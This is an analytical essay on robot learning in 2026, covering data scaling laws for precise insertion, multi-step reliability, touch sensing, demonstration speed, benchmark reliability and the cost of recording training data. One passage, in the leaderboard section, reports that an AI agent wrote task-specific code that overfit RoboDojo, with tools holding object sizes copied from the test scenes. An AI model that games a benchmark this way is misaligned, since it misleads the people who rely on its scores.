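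The paper's example dataset sizes run from 200 to 2,000 demonstrations, so the figures for 90% success are probably all extrapolations. The last figure is especially sensitive to a, since changing a from −0.19 to −0.20 would cut it by more than half.

In the table, going from a tolerance of 10 mm to 5 mm takes about 60 times the data. If a policy's positioning error shrank with the square root of the number of examples, as the error of an average does, halving the tolerance would take only four times the data. One likely reason for the difference is that part of the error doesn't shrink with more data.

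### A limit that data cannot pass

The paper's second law describes how the amount of data needed for a given success rate depends on the tolerance:

log(N) = m/(P − c) + n

P is the tolerance in millimeters, so a smaller P means a more precise task. The constants m and n depend on the task and the target success rate. The constant c is the finest precision the system can reach. As P approaches c, the fraction grows without limit, and so does the number of demonstrations.

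For the peg task, c is 2.35 mm, a clearance at which no amount of data would be enough for 90% success. Reaching that success rate takes about 1.5 times as many demonstrations when the clearance tightens from 10 mm to 9 mm, but roughly a hundred times as many when it tightens from 5 mm to 4 mm.

The limit depends on the whole system, including its sensors and its demonstrations. When the researchers removed the camera on the robot's wrist, the limit, c, rose to 3.85 mm. According to the law, a robot could therefore learn a 3 mm fit from enough data with the wrist camera, but not without it, however much data it had. A company that needs this precision from a robot without a wrist camera should buy one before it pays for more recordings.

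Better demonstrations lowered the limit to 1.27 mm. The original demonstrator paused at the hole to make two small corrections, and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 mm. The replacement went straight in and succeeded about half the time, but the researchers kept only its successes. The original demonstrations were harder to learn from because similar camera images could be followed by different movements.

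Reducing the variation between attempts lowered c to 1.00 mm. Such variation is a problem for general dexterity, which requires robots to be precise in unfamiliar places. Factories avoid the problem by limiting it.

The exact values of c are tentative because the researchers tested no clearance below 4 mm. They also calculated the second law's data points from the first law's fitted lines, sometimes by extrapolation, so the second law's close fit is weaker evidence for it. Each point in the first law comes from a single training run, so chance differences between runs could affect the exponents. Nobody has yet checked either law on a physical robot. The experiments also cover only imitation learning, and reinforcement learning might follow a different law.

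The broader finding is more believable than the numbers because the same pattern appeared in all three tasks. Halving failures in block stacking took about 14 times as much data with the widest blocks and on the order of 100,000 times as much with the narrowest. However, the ball task showed no clear scaling law until the researchers enlarged the network.

### A hundred steps in a row

Long jobs need high reliability at every step. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the job, the chance of completing n steps is p^n.

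| Success per step | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A robot that is 99% reliable at each step finishes a hundred-step job only about a third of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it must cut its failure rate per step from 1% to 0.1%. If failures fall with more data at the same exponents as in the peg task, that tenfold cut takes about 25 times as much data at 10 mm and 700 times as much at 5 mm.

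Most of the failures may come from a few difficult steps. In *Flash ALOHA*, Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) used ordinary teleoperated demonstrations to train a robot to put a battery into a remote control. The robot picked up the battery in every attempt, so more demonstrations of that step would not have helped. It placed the battery at the right angle in 90% of attempts, but only 60% got through the next stage, which prepares for the final push, and 55% succeeded overall.

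The formula underestimates success when a robot can notice a mistake and try again. Suppose it can repeat each failed step once, with the same 99% chance of success. The failure rate per step then falls to one in 10,000, and the robot completes a hundred steps 99% of the time. Recovery may explain much of the reliability of Generalist's GEN-1, which packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row. But a second attempt can't fix a broken glass. The robot also has to detect a failure before it can correct it, and a camera may not show that a plug is only halfway in.

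### Brooks's case for touch

Brooks argues that most robot companies are collecting the wrong data. Machine learning has succeeded in speech recognition, image labeling and language models, he writes, and in each case engineers already knew how to capture the useful part of the signal. Speech systems, for example, use sound-processing methods that telephone engineers developed while working out what a listener needs to hear. People have long been able to store and send sound, pictures and text, but they have no comparable technology for touch.

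Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. In an experiment from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips numbed, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long. The hairless skin of one hand contains about 17,000 sensors for light pressure, with around 1,000 at each fingertip, and muscles also sense force. Figure and Tesla planned to train their humanoids on video of people's hands. Brooks concludes that such video "can't possibly be enough" to teach dexterity.

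The woman in the match experiment still lit the match without fingertip touch, so for this task it made her faster and more reliable but was not essential. However, she could still feel forces elsewhere in her hand, and she had learned to use her fingers while her touch was intact.

Robots without touch sensors can also do some delicate work. With just 50 demonstrations, recorded in a different way, Yao and colleagues raised success at inserting the battery to 85%. Their robot used only cameras and joint sensors. With another of their policies, a robot tossed a ball from one arm to the other and caught it in 80% of attempts. These results count against the strongest version of Brooks's argument, that a robot needs recorded touch to learn any dexterous skill.

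They fit a more moderate version better. The operators guided the robot's arms by hand, so they could feel the battery press against the spring. Their sense of touch shaped the movements even though nobody recorded what they felt. Yao and colleagues write that the lack of touch sensing prevents their system from learning tasks that depend heavily on contact.

### What touch adds

Several teams have measured the benefit of touch directly. In *T-Rex*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model on about 23,000 hours of first-person video, then trained it on 100 hours of robot data that included touch. One part of the model plans each movement from camera images, and a faster part adjusts the movement several times using signals from the fingertips.

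*SimpleTouch* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) added touch to Physical Intelligence's π0.5 using only 50 demonstrations per task. *Spark-0* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) recorded 1,000 hours of people working in touch-sensing gloves, then pretrained models on the same data with and without the touch signals.

| Comparison | Without touch | With touch |
|---|---|---|
| Niu and colleagues: touch while working, six real tasks | 42% | 65% |
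| Yang and colleagues: touch while working, four real tasks | 37.5% | 71.3% |
| Chen and colleagues: touch in pretraining, five real tasks | 44% | 52% |
| Chen and colleagues: touch in pretraining, simulated humanoid | 52.5% | 71.7% |

The first two comparisons are good evidence that touch helps with contact-heavy tasks, although the researchers chose tasks where they expected it to help. Niu's scores also include partial credit. The third comparison used only 50 attempts per model, so the difference of four successes could easily be due to chance.

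Chen's simulated humanoid had no touch sensors. During pretraining, the gloves recorded where each hand was pressing on an object, and the model learned to predict those places from the camera image. Touch recordings can therefore improve a robot that works by sight alone. Brooks may be right that training data needs to include touch, even for robots that can't sense it.

Even with touch sensing, robots usually failed at the tightest fits. Yang and colleagues' robot inserted a USB plug in 30% of attempts, compared with 10% for π0.5 without touch, though each figure comes from only 20 attempts. None of the models that Chen and colleagues tested put all three test tubes into their slots. In Niu and colleagues' tests, simply feeding touch signals into π0.5 lowered its average from 17% to 6%. Yang and colleagues got better results by adding touch to the same model, which shows that how developers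 add touch matters a great deal.

The amount of touch data also seems to matter. When only 100 of the 1,000 hours included touch signals, Chen's model scored 59% on the simulated humanoid tasks and 40% on the real robot, where it did no better than the model pretrained without touch. With only two dataset sizes to compare, nobody can yet say how quickly performance improves as touch data increases.

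The supply of touch data is growing from a very low base. *Human-Centric Transferable Tactile Pre-Training for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2026) introduced 160 hours of egocentric video with touch data, covering more than 300 tasks. *TacClaw-Infinity* (2026) describes a dataset with more than 1,000 types of task from over 50 locations. It also explains that such data has been scarce because developers usually have to build sensors into a particular robot, calibrate them and then teleoperate the robot.

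Gloves remove some of that work, and Chen's also fit on the robot's hand, so human and robot recordings share one format. This is an early, crude form of the recording technology that Brooks said was missing. Each glove has 460 sensing points, but the researchers ignore 140 of them because bending the fingers produces false readings. That leaves 320, compared with about 17,000 sensors in the skin.

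### Why speed needs its own data

A robot can be precise and reliable but still too slow to be useful. A policy that imitates teleoperators also learns their pace, which is much slower than that of people using their own hands. *SpeedTuning* (Yuan, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that teleoperators need over 15 seconds to cut a strip of tape and attach it to a box, and over 22 seconds to put on a shoe with a Velcro strap. People using their own hands do either task in under five seconds. Practice only partly closes the gap. *DemoSpeedup* (2025) found that operators with over 100 hours of experience still couldn't move robot arms as fluently as their own hands, partly because they lacked touch and a clear view.

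Playing the learned movements back faster changes the physics. Doubling the speed of a movement quadruples the acceleration, so the motors need about four times the force to start and stop the same load. An arm that followed its commands closely at low speed may lag or overshoot. Generalist adds that friction behaves differently and camera images blur. A tea bag swings on its string at the same rate however fast the robot moves, so the gripper has to wait for the right moment to catch it. Slow demonstrations contain few examples of these effects.

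Yao and colleagues compared policies trained on slow and fast demonstrations. They first sped up the slow policy, either by sending its commands twice as often or by skipping every other command. They then trained a new policy on demonstrations in which people guided the arms by hand at close to human speed.

| Policy | Battery insertion | Clearing a table |
|---|---|---|
| Slow demonstrations, original speed | 55% in 17.9 seconds | 90% in 16.1 seconds |
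| Slow demonstrations, commands twice as often | 15% in 12.9 seconds | 85% in 9.3 seconds |
| Slow demonstrations, every other command skipped | 30% in 10.3 seconds | 85% in 9.3 seconds |
| Fast demonstrations | 85% in 5.7 seconds | 100% in 6.8 seconds |

Speeding up the slow policy barely affected table clearing but ruined battery insertion. *VOLT* (2026) also found that speeding up every action causes more failures, especially where the robot must move precisely. The fast demonstrations came from a different robot setup that let operators feel the contact, so speed alone doesn't explain the improvement.

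Developers can get more speed out of slow data if they choose when to speed the robot up. Yuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach a second policy when to hurry and when to slow down, which made robots more than 2.4 times as fast. Training only on the fastest recordings helps much less. *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior* (2026) describes a policy trained this way on DROID, a public robot dataset. The selected episodes were 1.5 times as fast as average, but the policy was only 1.07 times as fast as one trained on the whole dataset.

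Handheld grippers allow faster demonstrations because people can move them without waiting for a robot. But most of these devices estimate their position from a camera and motion sensors, which become less accurate at high speed. In one of Yao's tests, the position estimate from a phone mounted on a robot's wrist was off by more than 10 centimeters during a fast movement. The arm's joint sensors stayed accurate, but using them requires a robot for every recording. Some of the cheapest data to collect may therefore be the least accurate for work that is both fast and precise.

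## How well do published results predict success in an unfamiliar place?

A buyer wants to know how often a robot will succeed in their own kitchen or workshop. Most published results measure something else, such as how closely a model predicts recorded movements or how often a robot completes a few tasks its developer chose.

### How small errors grow

Researchers measure action-prediction error on recorded demonstrations, so they test the model only on situations that a demonstrator reached. A robot at work also has to recover from its own mistakes, which can put it in situations absent from the training data (covariate shift).

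A simple model shows how much the ability to recover from mistakes can matter. Suppose a policy makes one decision per second for 83 seconds, the average length of Hugging Face's shirt-folding demonstrations, and each decision has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the policy corrects each mistake at the next decision, it spends less than one second off course on average. If it can never recover, it spends an average of about 27 seconds off course and has a 43% chance of finishing without a mistake. Both policies can have the same error on the demonstrations, because the demonstrations don't include the situations that follow a mistake.

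*RoboDojo* reports that policies fail at precise tasks partly because they correct poorly after the robot leaves the demonstrated path. It also reports that small errors accumulate over long tasks, so a robot may complete the early steps and fail later.

Most of the evidence that prediction error is closely linked to success comes from models that share a design but had different amounts of data, as in *EgoScale* and *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*. Lin and colleagues found that the link could fail when the training method changed. *The Curse of Precision* kept the learning algorithm fixed and still found that prediction error didn't always track success. Lower prediction error is therefore reasonable evidence that more data improved a particular model, but it is a poor guide to how often a robot will finish a job.

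### What 19 successes in 20 establish

Counting completed tasks avoids this problem, but robot trials are slow, so researchers often run only 10 to 50 per task. If a robot succeeds in a share p of n trials, the Wilson formula gives a range of plausible values for its true success rate:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With 19 successes in 20 trials, p is 0.95 and the formula gives 0.877 ± 0.114, or about 76% to 99%. The robot could fail anywhere from just under one time in a hundred to almost one time in four.

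A robot that never fails in testing may still have a substantial failure rate. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for f of about 3/n.

| Successes in a row | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15% |
| 86, as in GEN-1's T-shirt folding | 3.5% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,800, as in GEN-1's block packing | 0.17% |

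The rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the developer didn't pick the best of several runs. Choosing the best results can make a policy look better than it is. *The Curse of Precision*, for example, reports the average of each policy's three highest success rates during training.

The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. Packing 1,800 blocks at one bench is weak evidence about performance at other benches. Predicting success in unfamiliar places requires counting the places tested as well as the attempts. Even if a robot worked reliably in all ten kitchens tested, the same calculation would only limit its failures to about a quarter of all kitchens.

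### Selected tasks and broad benchmarks

GEN-1's 99% success rates come from tasks that Generalist selected. In benchmarks, other people choose the tasks, and there are usually many more of them. In July 2026, Xiaomi's model succeeded in 57% of attempts on RoboCasa365 and averaged about 20 out of 100 on RoboDojo. These results show how much a success rate depends on who chooses the tasks, but they don't show that Xiaomi's model was worse than GEN-1, because the tasks were different.

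RoboCasa365 contains 365 household tasks in more than 2,500 simulated kitchens. According to *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, the standard test uses 50 tasks, made up of 18 simple ones and two sets of 16 longer ones. Developers can train on 100 demonstrations of each task in the official training data, which omits one of the longer sets. Xiaomi's 32% score on that set is the most relevant figure for a buyer who wants a robot to do new jobs.

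RoboDojo has 42 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot. They test five abilities: coping with changed scenes, precision, long sequences, memory, and following instructions for tasks absent from the training data ("Open tasks"). The success rate counts only completed tasks, while the score also gives credit for partial progress. Xiaomi scored 20 with a success rate of 14%.

When the benchmark appeared in July, the best of its 30 policies succeeded in 8.8% of simulated attempts. The best of ten policies succeeded in 12.8% of attempts on a separate set of 18 real-robot tasks. Expert teleoperators succeeded in 76% of attempts in simulation and 100% on the real robots, so the arms were capable of the tasks.

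### The leaderboards in late 2026

Scores on both benchmarks have risen quickly since July. In *HexaShell*, Gao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) list the RoboDojo results of October 30 and describe their own system, which now ranks first on RoboCasa365.

| Benchmark | System | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| RoboDojo, July | Best of the first 30 policies | 8.8% |
| RoboDojo, October | WALL-OSS-1.0-lite, a VLA | 35.0% |
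| RoboDojo, October | Q0-Preview, an agent | 68.9% |
| RoboCasa365, July | Xiaomi's model | 57.4% |
| RoboCasa365, November | Awomo-0.5I | 64.4% |
| RoboCasa365, November | HexaShell, an agent | 85.6% |

An agent here is a general-purpose AI model that operates the robot through software tools, and its score depends heavily on the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of RoboDojo attempts with the benchmark team's software and 69.9% with HexaShell, which gives it tools for measuring where objects are and checking movements in advance. Adding about a page of written advice for each task outside the Open group raised the HexaShell figure to 85%. Both HexaShell figures come from Gao and colleagues' own tests on public layouts. The advice came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, so a buyer with a new job should expect a success rate closer to 69.9% at first.

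Developers can also fit a system too closely to a benchmark. For an earlier version of HexaShell, an AI agent wrote about 78,000 lines of task-specific code. When Gao and colleagues stopped changing the code and ran it again, the code passed only 36% of the episodes used to develop it. They also found that the tools for seven tasks contained object sizes copied from the test scenes.

HexaShell's simulated results also come from a simulator that pauses while the model computes. On real robots, the system succeeded in 76 of 90 attempts at nine fairly simple tasks, most of them involving blocks. That gives a 95% interval of about 76% to 91% for its success rate on these tasks. Another AI model judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

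### When the scene changes

*How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) combined 395,092 trials of 44 policies on four simulated benchmarks. One policy succeeded in 97% of trials on LIBERO, an older benchmark, but ranked 38th overall. In RoboDojo's July results, the same policy succeeded in 0.02% of attempts.

Their data include 69 tasks that policies attempted both in a standard scene and in one with random changes, such as different lighting, clutter or backgrounds. The changes made every task harder. The typical effect would reduce a 50% success rate to 19% on the RoboDojo benchmark and to 8% on RoboTwin 2.0. Individual policies can lose more. *SLA* (2026) describes a model whose success rate at stacking bowls fell from 70% to 10% when the layout changed.

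Part of this drop reflects the training data. RoboDojo's demonstrations of these tasks all come from the standard scenes, and its training data includes only 100 demonstrations in varied scenes, all of them simpler. Lin and colleagues' policies did much better in new places because their training data covered many places. But broad pretraining alone doesn't solve the problem. Physical Intelligence's π0.5 had extensive pretraining, yet its RoboDojo score fell from 20.9 in standard scenes to 5.8 in changed ones.

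A new task in a familiar scene can be just as difficult. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 succeeded in only 0.75% of attempts at new tasks after training on demonstrations in the same scenes. It had probably learned to associate each scene with a particular task. The paper's own model, which learned through practice in simulation and reasons before each movement, succeeded in 57.4% of attempts. It also completed 18 of 30 trials on a real robot it had not trained on, which implies a true success rate of roughly 42% to 75% for those tasks.

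A policy's results on some benchmarks still help predict its results on others. When Yang and colleagues hid a policy's results on one benchmark and predicted them from the rest, their estimate of its average score was off by 6.8 points, compared with 11.9 when using the average of other policies. They forecast that RoboDojo will be saturated around September 2027, meaning that the best policy will have an expected score of at least 50% on nine-tenths of the tasks. A robot at that level could still fail far too often to work unsupervised.

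### A blind test with 1,800 trials

Developers usually test their own robots and know which model they hope will do best. The Toyota Research Institute reduced this source of bias in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), which compared policies pretrained on about 1,700 hours of robot data with policies trained from scratch on a single task. The researchers ran 1,800 trials on real robots, with 50 for each combination of task, policy and test condition.

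The people running the trials didn't know which policy was controlling the robot. For each starting arrangement, they tested every policy in random order and used an overlay on the camera image to put the objects back in the same positions. They scored each attempt with yes-or-no questions about its progress. Other staff checked about 27% of a larger set of nearly 2,700 trials and disagreed about success in 2.3% of them.

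In simulation, pretrained policies needed less than 30% as many demonstrations of a task to match policies trained from scratch. On a real robot that had to set a breakfast table, a pretrained policy given 15% of the demonstrations got further than a policy trained from scratch on all of them.

The benefit of pretraining was clearest in changed conditions. The pretrained policies received further training on each of 16 simulated tasks from the pretraining data. They were then significantly better than the policies trained from scratch at three tasks in ordinary conditions and at ten in changed ones. Without the further training, they were generally no better than the policies trained from scratch.

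The institute warns that its absolute success rates depend on how hard the researchers made the tasks, and they aimed for rates near 50%. Even with 50 trials, a measured rate of 50% has a 95% interval of about 37% to 63%. The study is strong evidence that pretraining helps, but a buyer can't use it to predict how often a robot will work.

### Testing in many places

RoboDojo's real-robot tests have similar protections against bias. Three people score every trial without knowing which policy they are watching. The organizers also fix the lighting, the table, the cameras and the starting layout, which makes comparisons fair but removes much of the variation a robot would meet in customers' homes.

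Other projects test policies at several sites. RoboArena ranks policies by comparing them in pairs on real robots, and NVIDIA reports that rankings on its simulated RoboLab benchmark correlate strongly with RoboArena's. Yang and colleagues also cite a project with more than a hundred test sites, in which rankings on different kinds of robot agreed only weakly. Rankings help a buyer choose between policies, but the top-ranked policy may still fail too often to be useful.

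A forecast of general dexterity needs success rates from many unfamiliar places. The survey formula from Lin's experiments shows why. Suppose a robot's success rate averages 80% across homes, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a tester has time for 200 attempts.

| Test | Approximate 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| 200 attempts in one home | 39 points |
| 10 attempts in each of 20 homes | 10 points |
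| One attempt in each of 200 homes | 6 points |

The most useful evidence would come from outside testers who chose homes and workplaces at random and repeated the same tasks with each new model. They would record how long each attempt took and how often a person had to help. If developers also disclosed how much data each model was trained on, forecasters could relate that amount to success in unfamiliar places.

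Xiaomi's comparison of models with different amounts of pretraining has some of these features, but the company ran the tests itself and used only four tasks.

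## How fast can people be paid to produce training data?

A company that wants more robot data usually has to pay someone to make it. How fast the supply grows depends on the price of a recorded hour, the number of people willing to record, and how often they do something new. In 2026, recordings became cheap enough for several companies to gather millions of hours of them, though most showed people rather than robots.

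### What an hour costs

A simple formula gives the cost of one usable hour:

C = (w + E/T)/u + q

Here w is the hourly pay, E is the price of the equipment, T is the number of hours it lasts, u is the usable share of the recorded time, and q is the cost of checking and labeling a usable hour.

If pay is $10 an hour and half of the recorded time is usable, each usable hour costs $20 in pay. ALOHA, a two-armed research robot for teleoperation, cost about $20,000 to build in 2023. If it lasts 4,000 hours, it adds $5 to each recorded hour, so a usable hour costs $30 before the cost of checking the data. The parts for one original UMI gripper cost about $370, so a pair that lasts 2,000 hours adds less than 40 cents to each recorded hour, and a usable hour costs about $21. Egocentric video needs only a small camera, so nearly all of its cost is pay, but a usable hour would cost about $100 if only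 a tenth of the video were usable.

In July 2026, the investment bank Nomura estimated prices for China's robot industry, 赵 reports in *野村谈人形机器人*. It put teleoperation at 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, and both handheld-gripper data and egocentric video at 100 to 300 yuan. The gap is wider than in the example above, partly because teleoperation wastes more time. Potter writes that only a fraction of teleoperated recordings are useful for training. Nomura also considers teleoperation one of the scarcest and most profitable kinds of data, so its price includes a margin that competition could reduce.

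Competition has already cut the price of video. The founder of a Chinese data company told the outlet 定焦One that buyers had bargained the price of egocentric video down from a listed 300 yuan an hour to a few tens of yuan. 定焦One's *具身智能，变天了* (2026) attributes the fall to repetitive recordings, the small share of footage that was usable, and too many sellers. Then OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the founder's company took more orders in two weeks than in the previous two months.

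The table converts Nomura's prices at seven yuan to the dollar.

| | Teleoperation | Handheld grippers | Egocentric video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment for one person | A robot and its controls, from about $20,000 | Two grippers, about $740 in parts | A small camera |
| Usable share | A fraction | No published figure | Low |
| Price per hour, July 2026 | $71 to $143 | $14 to $43 | $14 to $43, with later deals below $14 |
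| Main limits on growth | Robots, floor space, trained operators | Distributing grippers, tracking fast motion | Consent, checking, finding new tasks |

These prices are per recorded hour, and sellers rarely publish how much of each hour is usable. If half is usable, each usable hour costs twice the listed price. An hour of teleoperation also contains less work than an hour of people using their own hands, who produced movement sequences more than five times as fast in Ma and colleagues' samples.

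### Generalist's steady collection

Generalist had 270,000 hours of recordings in November 2025 and more than half a million by April 2026. In November it was already adding more than 10,000 hours a week, and 22 weeks at 10,000 hours would bring the total to 490,000. Nearly constant collection therefore explains the increase, although the two totals alone could suggest exponential growth with a doubling every five to six months.

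The two explanations lead to very different forecasts.

| Date | 10,000 hours added every week | Doubling every 5.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| December 2026 | 850,000 | 1.3 million |
| April 2028 | 1.5 million | 10 million |

Generalist described its collection as accelerating, and "more than half a million" is consistent with some acceleration, but two published totals are too few to measure it. Anyone who extends the doubling to 2028 is assuming that Generalist will have the budget to keep hiring more people and shipping more devices.

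Producing 10,000 hours of recordings a week would take only about 250 people, each recording for 40 hours. Generalist's data collectors wear pincers that *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* calls "data hands", so the company's total consists of hours recorded by people, even though it called its collection "robot data operations" in 2025.

### Figure's billion dollars

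Figure, which makes humanoid robots, moved much faster by recruiting the public. It first tried buying data, but found that vendors could not supply enough quantity, variety or quality. In August 2026 it announced Index, an app that pays people to record chores and other work. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that after four months the app had more than 44,000 weekly contributors and received 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day.

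By late September the app had 115,000 weekly users and received about 55 minutes of video a second, according to Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*. That is about 79,000 hours a day, nearly eight times what Generalist was adding in a week in November 2025. Users average less than five hours a week each, but together they record as much as 14,000 full-time workers would.

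By August, Figure had paid $15 million to the contributors who uploaded 16 million videos to its app, or about 94 cents per video. It has not published the total hours of video. If uploads grew steadily from zero over the four months, they came to about 2.6 million hours, and Figure paid about $6 per hour of video. If most of the growth came at the end, the total was smaller and the pay per hour was higher. The estimate excludes the cost of processing the video.

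Figure committed to spending "over $1B the next 12 months on data and compute" without saying how much would go to each, though news stories have described it as spending a billion dollars on recordings of chores. At $6 an hour, a year of uploads at the September rate would cost only about $170 million. Figure also wrote that it was on a path to "100x". If that means a hundred times the August uploads, a year of recordings would cost more than $9 billion at the same pay, so Figure would have to pay far less per hour or spend far more.

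### What the sixfold gain measured

In September, Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model on a humanoid robot in 30 rented homes near San Francisco that the robot had never entered. 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* reports that the robot had to put away 13 to 15 toys, make a bed, or fold towels and place them in a basket. Partly completed tasks received no credit, and a single safety intervention counted as failure.

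A model pretrained on Index succeeded in 56% of attempts, compared with 9% for a model of the same design without pretraining. 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) reports that the pretrained model succeeded in 237 of 420 attempts and that the evaluation was blind. This is unusually good evidence about unfamiliar places, because most robot studies test in far fewer of them. But Figure chose the tasks and ran the test itself, and all the homes were in one region.

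"Zero-shot" here means that the homes and objects were new. Figure had trained both models on the three tasks in other places, so the result doesn't show that the robot can do a chore it has never practiced. The weaker model also started from random weights, whereas Figure's previous model, Helix 02, started from a model of images and text. Any broad pretraining might therefore have produced some of the gain.

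The sixfold rise in success sounds larger than the equivalent fall in failures, from 91% to 44%. The test compared pretraining on Index with no pretraining, so we can't tell from it how much the next million hours will add. To estimate the effect of more data, Figure trained four models on increasing portions of Index, the largest eight times the smallest. The error in predicting the robot's actions fell smoothly as the data increased, and the errors of the models trained on less data could be used to predict the last model's error very accurately. Figure did not publish a matching series of success rates.

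Koetsier asks whether the robot could reach 95% success within a few months. If failures fell with data as slowly as in Xiaomi's test, cutting them from 44% to 5% would take about 1,400 times as much data. In that case, reaching 95% that soon would depend mainly on other improvements, such as better post-training.

### Did OpenAI buy ten million hours?

定焦One reports a Nomura estimate that OpenAI bought about 10 million hours of robot training data between September 2025 and August or September 2026. That was supposedly about 70% of the US supply, which implies a total of around 14 million hours.

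At 2,000 working hours a year, 10 million hours is 5,000 worker-years. OpenAI's own robot data laboratory, with about 100 people, could record only around 200,000 hours a year, so nearly all the data would have to come from outside. Buying it would cost between $140 million and $430 million at Nomura's prices for video and handheld-gripper data. OpenAI could easily afford that, since even the higher figure is about 4% of its reported operating loss for one quarter.

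Other evidence makes large purchases by AI laboratories plausible. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that three of the five leading laboratories are customers of Memories.ai, a startup that pays people to wear its cameras. The startup recorded more than a million hours in its first month of testing and aims to pass 10 million by March 2027.

Nomura's estimate that OpenAI bought 10 million hours of data is much less certain. 定焦One doesn't explain how Nomura reached it, or what share of the hours came from robots. In April 2026, Generalist described its own half a million hours as the world's largest dataset for pretraining robot models. Both claims could be true if OpenAI bought most of its data after April, or if much of it was plain video that Generalist wouldn't count. 定焦One puts the industry's cleaned, usable data at around a million hours. If that total includes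 OpenAI's data, at most about a tenth of what OpenAI bought was usable.

The article attributes Astra's ability to control robots to these purchases. That fits Vedder's account, but the article offers no evidence that OpenAI trained Astra on the purchased data. The last purchases in the estimate probably came too late to be used in training a model released on September 3.

### Robot hours and human hours

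The largest robot collection in the table below has 20,000 hours, while several human collections have a million or more. Adding them together would hide this difference.

Two smaller datasets show what researchers outside the largest companies can gather. *RDT2* describes a model trained on more than 10,000 hours of data from a handheld device. In *FineART*, Choghari, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) released 1,718 hours of robot recordings covering 151 tasks, with a written label for every step.

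| Date | Collection | Robot hours | Human hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Open X-Embodiment (open) | 2,000 to 3,000 | None |
| 2025 | Toyota Research Institute | 1,700 | None |
| November 2025 | Generalist | None | 270,000 |
| 2026 | Wu, Lu and colleagues | 20,000 | None |
| 2026 | *RDT2* | None | Over 10,000 |
| 2026 | *EgoScale*, pretraining | None | 20,854 |
| 2026 | HumanNet | None | 1 million |
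| 2026 | Dyna Robotics | None | Over 1 million |
| April 2026 | Generalist | None | Over 500,000 |
| July 2026 | Xiaomi, handheld grippers | None | Over 100,000 |
| August 2026 | Figure's Index, before filtering | None | Perhaps 2.6 million |
| September 2026 | OpenAI's reported purchases | Unknown | Up to 10 million |
| October 2026 | *FineART* (open) | 1,718 | None |
| November 2026 | Memories.ai, first month | None | Over 1 million |

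The human hours also differ from one another. Generalist's and Xiaomi's hours include recorded gripper movements, while Dyna's are video without recorded actions. Index's total includes videos that Figure may later reject.

### What a billion dollars buys

The next table divides a billion dollars by several prices. A worker-year is again 2,000 recorded hours.

| Price per recorded hour | Where the price comes from | Hours | Worker-years |
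|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | Estimated pay on Index | 167 million | 83,000 |
| $14 | Video or handheld grippers, low | 70 million | 35,000 |
| $43 | Video or handheld grippers, high | 23 million | 12,000 |
| $71 | Teleoperation, low | 14 million | 7,000 |
| $143 | Teleoperation, high | 7 million | 3,500 |

A company that already has 10 million hours of human video could reach 100 million for about $500 million to $4 billion. Large AI companies can afford this and could do it within a year or two. The next tenfold increase, to a billion hours, would cost $5 billion to $39 billion at the same prices. Paid collection can't keep growing tenfold every year or two unless prices fall sharply or robots begin to earn the money back.

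Training on the recordings also takes time and money. In November 2025, Generalist's computers could feed a model about 60,000 hours of recordings per day. At that speed, one pass through 100 million hours would take more than four years. Figure has committed $3.5 billion to computing power, which suggests that the recordings may cost less than the computing power needed to train on them.

### Robot collection centers in China

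Teleoperation is harder to scale up because every operator needs a robot. In China, companies and government-backed organizations have built centers where many operators work side by side. One state-backed center opened in Shanghai in January 2025 with about 100 humanoid robots.

If a center runs 100 robots for two eight-hour shifts a day, 300 days a year, and half of that time produces recordings, it would record 240,000 hours a year, far more than the public supply of robot data. Nomura expects the industry to need about 10 million hours of data a year once it ships 100,000 humanoids annually, with about 30% of those hours coming from teleoperation. Supplying those 3 million hours would take about 1,250 robots, or roughly a dozen such centers. China could easily afford that, and public money can keep a center open when the market price of data falls below the center's costs.

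However, a center produces many hours of data in very few places, and Lin and colleagues found that repetition in familiar places soon stops helping. An app can reach thousands of real kitchens, compared with the several mock ones a center can build.

The Chinese data company 觅蜂科技 launched such an app in September 2026. Its chief executive, Yao Maoqing, said that most customers talked about 10,000 hours of data in early 2025, and that some now ask for 10 million (张, 2026, *机器人开始向更多人类买数据*). In a month of testing, the app attracted 20,000 registered users but only 13,000 submissions, so signing people up may be easier than getting them to record.

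### Who agrees to the recording?

Five thousand worker-years is tiny by global standards, so a shortage of people is unlikely to limit data collection for ordinary chores. Companies already recruit widely. *To train robots, AI companies are paying people in India* (Hadid, 2026) describes people there filming their own housework for money. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) reports that a US staffing app better known for finding line cooks now offers similar work.

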